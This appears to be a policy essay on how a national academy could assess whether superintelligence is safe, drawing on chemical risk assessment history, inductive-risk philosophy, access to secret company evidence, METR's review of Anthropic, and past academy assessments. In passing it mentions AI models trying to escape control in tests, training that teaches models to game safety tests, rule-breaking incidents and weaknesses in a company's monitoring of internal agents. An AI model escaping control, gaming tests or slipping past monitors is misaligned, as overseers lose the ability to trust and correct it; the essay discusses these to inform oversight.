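By the early 1980s US agencies were in bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and some critics feared that policy was distorting the agencies' reading of the science. Congress asked for a study of whether to separate the assessment of risks from the regulation of them. The outcome was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book. Its committee divided the assessment of a chemical into four steps:

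1. hazard identification, which establishes whether the chemical causes a particular harm;
2. dose-response assessment, which relates the size of the dose to the probability of harm;
3. exposure assessment, which measures or estimates how much of the chemical reaches people; and
4. risk characterization, which combines these results into a description of the risk and its uncertainty.

A committee on superintelligence could follow roughly the same steps. It would ask whether AI systems can pursue goals that their developers did not intend, how the chance of losing control changes as systems become more capable, how many copies would run and what they could access, and what overall risk follows. The second step would be the hardest, as it was for chemicals. By 1983, the largest recorded animal study had used 24,000 animals to find the dose that raised the tumour rate by 1%, but regulators often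 worried about risks between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. Several curves fitted such data about equally well but predicted different risks at lower doses. The same problem had split the BEIR III committee on radiation.

Risk management is the process of deciding what to do about a risk. The National Research Council held that it includes the value judgments about which risks are acceptable and what controls are worth their cost. The committee wanted agencies to keep assessment and management distinct in their thinking and their documents, but it advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation because the people doing the two jobs need to talk to each other.

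The committee also admitted that assessors make policy choices of their own, because where data are lacking they must choose an assumption, such as which dose-response curve to use at low doses. It recommended that agencies write these choices into general guidelines in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient assumption for a particular chemical. Before seeing any developer's results, an academy could likewise announce how it would extrapolate from one generation of AI models to the next.

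Thirteen years later, another committee had the task of improving how agencies translate risk assessments into a form that officials and the public can use. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) concluded that translation was not enough, because an accurate summary does not help people whose questions the scientists never studied. One of its examples was a hazardous-waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio. Officials ordered test burns to reduce the uncertainty about its risks, but the tests increased the controversy. Some opponents objected that by the time the results came in, too much money would have gone into the plant for the government to refuse it. The same objection would apply to a law that let a company build most of a superintelligence before a committee judged whether it was safe.

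The committee proposed combining analysis with deliberation. In analysis, experts use rigorous and repeatable methods to answer factual questions. In deliberation, officials, experts and the people affected discuss which questions to ask and what the answers mean. The National Academies wanted both throughout the process, but involving more people did not make acceptability a scientific question. The committee wrote that "science alone can never be an adequate basis for a risk decision". It explained that no amount of analysis can determine whether a 30% lifetime risk of cancer for one person is better or worse than a 15% risk for each of two people. The expected number of cancers is 0.3 in both cases, so the choice depends on how much one cares about spreading the risk.

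The third study, the National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2008), addressed a risk assessment process that had become very slow. *Science and Decisions* reported that an assessment of the solvent trichloroethylene, begun in the 1980s, was still unfinished. The committee thought some people had misread the Red Book as requiring agencies to shield assessors from the decisions their work would inform. It advised the Environmental Protection Agency to list its options first, including doing nothing, and then use risk assessment to compare them. It still insisted that officials' preferences must not influence the estimates.

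The National Research Council also criticised one way the agency labelled doses as safe. For many harms other than cancer, the agency calculated a "reference dose" that it considered unlikely to cause appreciable harm. This separated safe doses from possibly dangerous ones without indicating how large the risk was on either side. The committee proposed a replacement that would show what share of a population fell above or below an acceptable level of risk, and with what confidence. Scientists could calculate that share once someone had defined the acceptable level.

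Over 25 years, the Academies' committees gave officials and the public a larger role in assessing risks, but they never made scientists responsible for deciding which risks society should take. An academy that declared superintelligence safe on its own authority would have to abandon that position.

### Whether scientists can keep values out of the estimate

The division of labour is simplest if scientists can finish the estimate before anyone's values affect it. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that they cannot. Applied to a committee on superintelligence, his argument has these steps:

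1. The committee must accept or reject a hypothesis, for example that a certain method will keep a superintelligence under control.
2. Evidence never makes such a hypothesis certain.
3. The committee must therefore decide how strong the evidence has to be before it accepts the hypothesis.
4. How strong it should be depends on how bad it would be to make a mistake.
5. How bad a mistake would be is a question of values.
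6. The committee therefore has to make a value judgment in order to accept or reject the hypothesis.

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that people should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also asked how sure Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. That case is similar to judging whether superintelligence is safe, since a few experts had to decide on behalf of everyone else how much evidence was enough.

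In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise. He argued that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. Jeffrey noted that a single hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes. People should be surer that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus before giving it to children than before giving it to animals, so no single threshold suits both uses. His proposal would suit an academy, which could report a 1% chance of catastrophe and let legislators decide whether to accept it.

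Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, and so must again decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that people can hold a belief to some degree without first accepting a claim about that degree. This seems right for one person's private beliefs, but it helps less with a committee, whose members have to agree that the evidence justifies publishing 1% instead of 3%.

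Heather Douglas gave a stronger answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that values affect research well before anyone has a probability to report. She examined studies of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of liver tissue disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting doubtful cases as tumours may lead to needless regulation, while leaving them out may expose people to a carcinogen. The data that statisticians use to calculate a probability already reflect these decisions.

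People who test AI systems face similar decisions. Suppose that in 1,000 trials a model clearly tries to escape control twice and behaves ambiguously 18 times. The failure rate is 0.2% if the testers ignore the ambiguous cases and 2% if they count them all. Statistical conventions also involve a judgment about which errors are acceptable. The National Academies observed that the usual starting assumption of no effect puts a greater burden of proof on people who want to restrict an activity than on those who want to pursue it. A researcher who uses the common 5% significance level and 80% power accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no danger and a 20% chance of missing a real one.

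Douglas's argument shows that Jeffrey's proposal cannot remove values from an estimate entirely, but that is not a reason for the committee to decide which risk is acceptable. The committee can publish both 0.2% and 2% and explain how the testers scored the doubtful cases. Readers can then recalculate the estimate and choose for themselves, which they could not do if the committee published only a verdict of "safe".

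### How the stakes set the threshold

Whether an estimated risk is acceptable depends on the standard used, and a simple one from decision theory is to go ahead if the expected value is positive. Let B be the benefit if superintelligence goes well and L the loss if it ends in catastrophe, both measured on the same scale and relative to keeping the ban. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected value of going ahead is (1 − p)B − pL, which is positive when p is less than B/(B + L).

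| Size of the loss | Highest acceptable probability of catastrophe | Expected value of proceeding at a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| equal to B | 50% | +0.98B |
| 10 times B | 9.1% | +0.89B |
| 99 times B | 1% | 0 |
| 1,000 times B | 0.1% | −9.01B |
| 1 million times B | 0.0001% | about −10,000B |

Suppose two members of a committee agree that the risk of catastrophe is 1%. One thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as success would be good, and the other thinks it would be a thousand times as bad. If they weigh each outcome by its probability, the first should favour going ahead and the second should oppose it. Research that only confirmed the 1% would not settle their dispute. Someone who counted all the future generations that extinction would prevent might judge the loss to be a million or more times greater than the benefit, and would then reject risks far too small for any existing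 test to detect.

The estimate can still determine the decision. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. They should oppose going ahead even if the loss is only ten times the benefit.

A committee can also affect the result by how it combines its members' estimates. If half of them put the risk at 0.1% and half at 10%, the ordinary average is about 5%. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is 1%. A legislator who thought the loss was 50 times the benefit would accept a risk of up to about 2%, and so would go ahead if given the geometric mean but not if given the ordinary average. The committee should therefore publish the individual estimates along with any average.

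The rule also assumes that keeping the ban carries no risk of catastrophe. If the ban carries a risk q, and a legal superintelligence would remove that risk, the threshold rises to (B + qL)/(B + L). In the earlier invented example, a secret project gave the ban a 10% risk of catastrophe over ten years. The threshold would then be about 18% for the person who thinks the loss is ten times the benefit, and about 10% for the person who thinks it is a thousand times. Because keeping the ban is now risky too, the second person's threshold is about a hundred times higher than before, even though their values haven't changed.

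Experience with unacceptable side effects had made the Food and Drug Administration cautious about human trials of drugs that had not been tested extensively in animals. AIDS patients' advocates and doctors wanted faster access, and the agency adopted quicker procedures for some situations after recognising that its usual assumptions did not always apply, according to the National Academies. People dying of an untreatable disease can reasonably accept a risk that healthy people should refuse. AI companies may make a comparable argument about the diseases that superintelligence could cure, but most of the people they would put at risk are not dying.

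### What the calculation leaves out

The rule adds up benefits and losses but does not account for whether the people at risk have consented. When New Jersey officials wanted to drop baits containing a rabies vaccine for raccoons, they first used a survey and public meetings to find out whether residents would accept the experiment. A company building superintelligence would expose everyone on Earth to a much greater danger. The Statement's second condition, strong public support, partly addresses the need for consent, but voters in one country cannot consent for people elsewhere.

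It also leaves out who gains and who loses. Everyone would face the risk of extinction, while a developer's shareholders and the citizens of a few rich countries might receive most of the benefit. The total B could then be enormous even if most people had little to gain. The National Research Council saw the unequal distribution of costs and benefits as one cause of the bitter disputes over chemicals, so better estimates alone would probably not end a similar dispute over AI.

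Irreversibility causes a different problem. A 1% chance of killing all roughly 8 billion people has the same expected death toll, 80 million, as an event that is certain to kill 80 million. But the certain event would leave survivors who could rebuild and learn from the mistake. Someone using the rule can allow for this by making L larger, though people will disagree about how much.

The rule also assumes that the choice is now or never. A person who thinks the loss is ten times the benefit has a threshold of 9%, so the rule would approve going ahead at a risk of 5%. But if a few years of research would cut the risk to 3% and reduce the benefit by 2%, waiting would be better, with an expected value of about 0.65B compared with 0.45B for going ahead now. An academy could help by estimating how quickly research is reducing the risk, which is more useful for this choice than knowing whether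 the risk is already below a threshold.

### Three forms a verdict could take

An academy judging whether superintelligence is safe could let its readers decide how much risk is acceptable, apply a legislature's decision, or decide for itself. The figures below are invented.

| Form of verdict | Example | Who decides what risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with its uncertainty | The chance of catastrophe within ten years is about 1%, and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. | whoever acts on the report |
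| Finding against a legal threshold | The evidence does not show that the chance is below the 0.1% that the law allows. | the legislature |
| Declaration of safety | Superintelligence will be safe. | the committee |

An academy could most easily defend a probability stated with its uncertainty. This fits the position that the Academies' committees have taken since 1983, and it lets Bengio, Tegmark and a government apply their own standards to the same estimate. But there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency, so the figure would mostly express the members' judgment. A range as wide as 0.1% to 10% would be honest, but ministers could use it to justify almost any decision. An academy might also have to admit that it could not defend any range.

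A legal threshold would leave the value judgment to people whom voters can remove. American regulators set such a threshold when they limited the radiation that people could receive from the planned nuclear-waste store at Yucca Mountain. Legislators do not always like the results of their own thresholds. The Delaney clause of 1958 banned food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, which left scientists only the factual question. When tests on rats linked the sweetener saccharin to cancer in the 1970s, Congress passed a special law to keep it on the market. The scientists could report their findings without deciding whether saccharin was worth the risk, and Congress had to take responsibility for the exception.

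A law that sets a risk threshold should define the catastrophe, the period and the required degree of confidence. If the threshold were 0.1% and the committee's best estimate were 0.05%, but the evidence could not rule out 2%, the system would pass a test based on the best estimate and fail one that required 95% confidence that the risk was below the threshold.

The threshold might also be impossible to verify. Researchers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a failure rate is below 0.01%. They could not safely run one trial on a superintelligence that might escape. Unless researchers had found another kind of proof, a committee could report only that the evidence was insufficient. The ban would then stay in place, which is what a legislature should want if it has put the burden of proof on developers.

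A declaration of safety would be the hardest to defend, because it does not state how much risk counts as acceptable. Readers could not tell from the signatures whether members agreed about the size of the risk, since each member would also be judging how much risk to accept. Calling something safe does little harm when the risk is far below any level that people seriously dispute, as with commercial flying, which most people are content to call safe. No evidence about superintelligence comes close to showing a risk that low.

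Read literally, the Statement requires a declaration, because its condition is a consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", without a probability or threshold. "Controllably" needs a standard as much as "safely" does, though it may sound more factual, because a system that obeys a shutdown order 99.9% of the time is controllable enough for some purposes but not for others. Supporters could fairly reply that the Statement is a short public appeal, not a draft law.

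But if a legislature copied the phrase into a statute, whichever committee had to interpret it would decide how much risk is acceptable. The legislature should instead define "safely" as a maximum probability of specified catastrophes, and ask the academy whether the evidence shows that the risk is below that maximum. The academy should publish its probability estimate and its uncertainty with the finding, so that people who disagree with the legislature's threshold can apply another.

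## Access to company models and classified evidence

A committee can compare the risk of superintelligence with a legal threshold only if it has evidence about the systems it is assessing. AI companies hold most of that evidence, and governments hold some of the rest. An academy cannot subpoena either. It can ask for documents, negotiate a contract that provides them, and withhold its verdict if it does not receive them.

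### What a committee would need to see

| Evidence | What it contains | What the committee could not judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | scores from all of the developer's tests, including abandoned ones | whether the developer published only the tests that went well |
| Training records | the data, rewards and computing power that produced the model | whether training made the model safer or only better at the tests |
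| Incident logs | occasions when models broke rules during ordinary work | how models behave when nobody is testing them |
| Internal models | systems that the staff use but the public cannot | what the newest systems can do |
| Weights | the numbers that determine a model's behaviour | what happens inside the model, as opposed to what it does |
| Government intelligence | reports of espionage and of secret projects abroad | whether a thief could take the system, or whether someone is breaking the ban |

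Test results are hard to interpret without training records. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures AI time horizons, notes that companies publish alignment test scores but outsiders struggle to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the tests. Cotra also argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove.

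Incident logs omit whatever monitoring misses. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitored its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

Internal models matter because the public may see a new system months after the company's staff do, or never. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that they improved steadily apart from one sudden jump. The data on internal models do not fit that account.

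A committee would need the weights for fewer questions, such as whether researchers can detect a hidden goal by examining a model's internal workings. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model, so it would be safer for the committee's experts to do their experiments on the developer's computers.

Companies have sometimes granted deep access voluntarily. In a pilot exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning that the models wrote as they worked.

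### How academies handle secrets

To read classified documents, a committee member needs a security clearance, which only the government can grant. A government that wanted the ban lifted could therefore keep a critic from seeing the evidence by refusing a clearance or taking a year to decide. To see company secrets, members usually sign a confidentiality agreement, whose terms the company has to accept.

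In either case the committee hears the material in closed session and publishes a version of its report without the secrets, as the U.S. Code permits. The Academy decides which meetings to close and which documents to withhold, but it cannot declassify anything, so the agency that owns a classified document decides whether it can be published. The law does not require an agency or a company to give the committee anything.

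### The review of the anthrax investigation

In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) relied heavily on new genetic tests to trace the spores, and in 2008 it asked the National Academies to review the science. The summary of the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) describes what the review committee received and when.

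The investigation had produced 5,750 grand jury subpoenas. The committee had to rely on its contract with the FBI, under which it received two boxes of about 9,000 pages and several briefings, some of them closed to the public. The FBI did not provide its scientific conclusions in writing, and the conclusions its officials presented to the committee differed from those the Department of Justice gave the public. In February 2010, while the committee was still deliberating, the department closed the case. It had concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who had died in 2008, was solely responsible.

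The committee received another 641 pages at the end of the study. It also learned for the first time that investigators had collected samples at an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. Some samples gave inconsistent signs of DNA from the strain in the letters, though nobody could grow anthrax from them. This evidence could have been relevant to where the spores came from, but the committee received only limited information about it. It called for a more thorough scientific review of all the data, including the relevant classified documents.

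The committee still contradicted its sponsor's side on an important point, finding that the science alone could not establish the origin of the spores and that the link to a flask at Ivins's institute was less conclusive than the department had stated. Readers could also check much of the committee's work, because the contract required the Academies to open the FBI's documents to the public once the report came out. A developer might agree to a similar delayed release of its incident logs, but it would be much less likely to agree to one for training methods that its competitors could still use.

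### The inquiry into Toyota's software

In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars after reports of unintended acceleration. The company blamed floor mats and sticking pedals, but some drivers and members of Congress suspected the electronic throttle. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, lacked the expertise to settle the question, so the government asked NASA to examine the electronics and the National Academies to study the safety of car electronics more broadly.

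NASA's engineers got access to Toyota's proprietary software, analysed more than 280,000 lines of it, and tested the hardware. In February 2011 they reported finding no electronic flaw that could open the throttle wide enough to cause the dangerous incidents, but added that this did not mean that one could not occur. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, left out this qualification when he announced that "the verdict is in" and that electronics were not the cause.

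The academy committee did not repeat NASA's work. In *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012), it concluded that the regulator had been justified in closing its investigation, partly because of NASA's examination. But it was troubled that the regulator had needed outside help to answer the public's questions about electronics convincingly.

The next year an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash involving a 2005 Camry. Michael Barr, a software expert who had studied the source code for the plaintiffs, testified that defects in it could cause unintended acceleration. He also testified that NASA had believed the computer's main memory had a protection against errors that it lacked. Toyota settled before the jury considered punitive damages. A jury's verdict is not a scientific finding, and NASA may have been right about the cause of most incidents. But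 if Barr was right about the memory, NASA's mistake also weakened the academy's conclusion, and the committee was poorly placed to notice it. An academy that relied on a specialist group's tests of a superintelligence would run the same risk. It should at least have a few of its own members examine the model alongside the specialists.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the closest thing so far to an academy study of a frontier developer's confidential information. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment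 but had free use of Anthropic's models.

The access was deep but limited. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further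 acceleration over the next year. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team had some disagreements about the estimates.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

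The main public evidence that remains is an index of benchmark scores, which can support quite different conclusions.

| Analysis of the benchmark index | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

A sceptic could use these figures to argue that Anthropic had barely accelerated. METR's reply would depend partly on measurements it cannot show, so the sceptic would have to decide how far to trust METR. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

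METR disclosed two facts that bear on that trust. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An academy depends less on such access, because judging AI models is a small part of its work. But if it expected to judge the next model, it would also have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

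An outsider with access can still discover things that the public could not. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same document, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

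The published evidence can also be too weak to support a correct verdict. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because other evidence had since appeared, including the results of its own tests.

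Legislators have not been able to see the full assessment of Anthropic's research either. Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted text on 27 November, and the company refused on 4 December. White (2026), writing for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from Parliament. Developers can certainly refuse the Royal Society if they can refuse a parliamentary committee.

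The fact that Anthropic agreed with METR does not solve the problem of trust. A developer would also agree with a finding that its superintelligence was safe, and would have far more to gain if the public believed it.

### Making secret evidence usable

The law could require developers to disclose what a committee needs. Under a ban that puts the burden of proof on developers, a company that wants a favourable verdict already has a reason to cooperate, but it also has a reason to leave out its worst results. The committee might also need a rival's records, since the rival may have tried the same method and seen it fail. Mowshowitz relayed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, but a subpoena can obtain only existing records. A permanent duty would be better if it required every frontier developer to keep incident logs and run tests the committee specified,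 with penalties for omissions.

Some of the evidence would still have to stay secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some of it would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. The first reason is stronger, because a government can compensate a company for a lost trade secret but cannot recall dangerous information. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views and find out which evaluators are competent, but she accepts that evaluators will have to negotiate some redactions.

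For evidence that must stay secret, an academy could clear perhaps four members of a 15-member committee to read everything and write a public summary. The other 11 would have to sign a verdict based on evidence they had not seen. A cleared member who disagreed could publish a dissent but not the evidence for it. Clearing the whole committee would take longer, but every member could then see the evidence before signing. A second cleared group, chosen separately, could study the same material and reach its own finding before seeing the first group's. If the two agreed, readers would have a better reason to believe them than one group's reputation, though both might make the same mistake.

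Stating what the company withheld takes little effort, and METR has shown how to do it. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing parts, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), stated that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but had redacted nothing. No academy should accept a veto, because a developer could use it to hide an unfavourable verdict from the public. The academy should also list what it asked for and did not get.

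The last remedy is a rule that missing evidence counts against a finding of safety. Suppose a committee thinks there is a 70% chance that an unpublished test went well. It expects the developer to withhold a good result 20% of the time, to protect trade secrets, and a bad one 80% of the time. If the developer withholds the result, the chance that the test went well falls to about 37%. If the developer would have withheld good and bad results equally often, the chance stays at 70%, but the developer still has not shown that the system is safe.

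If the rule covered everything the public cannot see, a favourable verdict would be almost impossible, because some evidence about superintelligence will always be too dangerous to publish. An intelligence agency or a rival company could also prolong the ban by withholding its files. A workable version would treat evidence differently depending on who withheld it and from whom.

| Evidence | How the committee should treat it |
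|---|---|
| The committee saw it and can publish it | it can support a finding of safety |
| The committee saw it but cannot publish it | it can support the finding only if a second cleared group agrees |
| The developer seeking the verdict refused to provide it | it counts against the finding |
| Somebody else refused to provide it | the committee reports the gap and widens its estimate of the risk |

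A developer could still keep its most valuable secrets from the committee under this rule, but it would have to leave its superintelligence unbuilt.

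## How earlier academy assessments of new technologies have held up

An academy could appoint a good committee, give it the right question and all the evidence, and still reach the wrong answer. Academies have assessed new technologies for decades, so some of their conclusions can now be checked. Their record shows how careful committees have gone wrong and how other people have discovered the errors, though a government could not use it to determine whether a verdict on superintelligence would be right.

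### How to score an assessment

A long report contains many claims, and some may hold up while others fail. Four questions help to score each one.

1. Was the claim testable? "This chemical may cause harm" can hardly turn out false, but "this chemical will destroy 7% of the ozone layer" can.
2. Did later evidence bear it out?
3. Did the committee state its uncertainty, and did the truth fall within the range it gave?
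4. Did the assessment come early enough for a government to act on it?

The four cases below cannot show how often academies are wrong, because they are well known, and people tend to remember assessments that were strikingly right, strikingly wrong or bitterly disputed. Even four randomly chosen cases, all of them right, would be too few, because academies that were wrong 53% of the time would still produce that result in about one sample in 20.

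Nobody appears to have systematically evaluated academy assessments. A good evaluation would cover every assessment from some period, list the testable claims before looking at the outcomes, and have people with no stake in the subject judge those claims. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did something similar for political experts. He scored thousands of their forecasts over about two decades, and many of the experts did little better than chance.

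### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. The National Academy of Sciences then asked him to lead a committee on the dangers. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They wrote that their concern rested on potential risk, because few data on actual hazards existed.

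The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger, and the National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in June 1976. In later tests, volunteers swallowed the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which soon disappeared from their guts. Specialists in infectious disease who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn this strain into an epidemic germ. The institutes proposed looser rules that September and adopted them at the end of 1978. Around the same time, government scientists fed mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse virus, and the mice did not become infected.

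Berg's committee timed its warning well and was candid about uncertainty. Its specific fear, that altered bacteria would escape and spread disease, was testable, and this has not happened in half a century of such experiments. The pause was still reasonable, since nobody had that evidence in 1974 and it did little harm. The scientists who asked for it were more believable because they were holding up their own research. They were less believable in this respect when many of them later argued for relaxing the rules, as critics said at the time.

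### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that sunlight would break them down high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Between 1976 and 1984 the National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of how much of the world's ozone would eventually disappear if companies went on releasing CFCs at a steady rate.

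| Year of report | Main estimate of ozone loss | Wider range |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% | 2% to 20% |
| 1979 | about 16.5% | 5% to 28% |
| 1982 | 5% to 9% | |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% | |

The estimates changed mainly because chemists kept remeasuring how fast the relevant gases react. The 1979 range was meant to leave only a small chance that the true value lay outside it, but within five years the Academy's best estimate had fallen below that range. By 1984 a reader could reasonably have concluded that the science was settling and that the danger was smaller than it had seemed.

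In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the processing software had flagged them as probable errors. The Academy's committees had calculated reactions between gases, but the ozone destruction over Antarctica depended on reactions on the surface of icy cloud particles, which none of the four estimates included.

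The forecasts were for the eventual worldwide average, so the ozone hole, which was confined to one region and one season, did not strictly refute them. But by the early 1990s the worldwide average was about 5% below its pre-1980 level, already a larger drop than the 1984 report had forecast for the long run. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo caused part of that loss.

The basic claim that CFCs destroy ozone was testable and correct, and the Academy confirmed it nine years before the ozone hole became known. The 1976 committee thought some regulation would almost certainly be needed, though it advised waiting up to two years for better data. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The Academy's estimates of how much ozone would be lost were much less accurate, and the last one before the hole was discovered predicted the smallest loss. The estimates' ranges covered uncertainty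 about known reactions but not the possibility that scientists had missed one, as they had.

If three successive committees on superintelligence put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 3% and 1%, the decline could mean that alignment research was succeeding or that each committee had refined its estimates of the same known failures.

### Nanotechnology

In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre. Newspapers were then running many stories about "grey goo", a hypothetical swarm of tiny machines that would copy themselves until they had consumed everything on Earth. The working group, led by the engineer Ann Dowling, reported in July 2004.

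*Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties*, published in 2004 by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, found that most nanotechnologies posed no new risks. The exception was loose nanoparticles and nanotubes, which can be more toxic than larger pieces of the same substance. The report compared carbon nanotubes to asbestos because both are thin, durable fibres. It recommended that regulators treat loose nanoparticles and nanotubes as new chemicals, that factories and laboratories handle them as if they were hazardous, and that nobody deliberately release them into the environment until more was known. It found no evidence that anyone would build self-copying machines in the foreseeable future.

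Nobody has built the self-replicating machines imagined in the "grey goo" scenario, but the warning about nanotubes held up well. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh injected long nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and saw inflammation and scarring like that caused by asbestos. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans.

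This case did best on the four tests, but the working group made fairly safe claims. It said that some particles might be dangerous and that scientists should find out whether they were, a much weaker claim than a forecast of ozone loss. The government was also slow to pay for the research. Its own Council for Science and Technology criticised the lack of progress in 2007, and the European Union did not add explicit requirements for nanomaterials to its main chemicals law until 2018.

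The working group's assessment of grey goo is the closest parallel to a judgment about superintelligence. No experiment could rule out a grey goo catastrophe, but the group was right to dismiss it because nobody had a workable design for a self-replicating nanomachine and no company was trying to build one. A committee could not dismiss a catastrophe from superintelligence on the same grounds, because several companies are trying to build it.

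### Genetically engineered crops

The Academies' 2016 report on engineered crops drew on far more evidence than the other three assessments. The committee examined almost 900 publications covering two decades, heard 80 speakers and read more than 700 public comments. North Americans had eaten engineered food since the mid-1990s, while people in Britain and western Europe had eaten very little. The committee therefore compared long-term trends in cancer, obesity, kidney disease, autism, coeliac disease and food allergies in the two regions. It found no pattern that suggested engineered food was a cause, and no substantiated evidence that the foods on sale were riskier to health than conventional ones. It acknowledged that such comparisons could miss subtle or slow effects.

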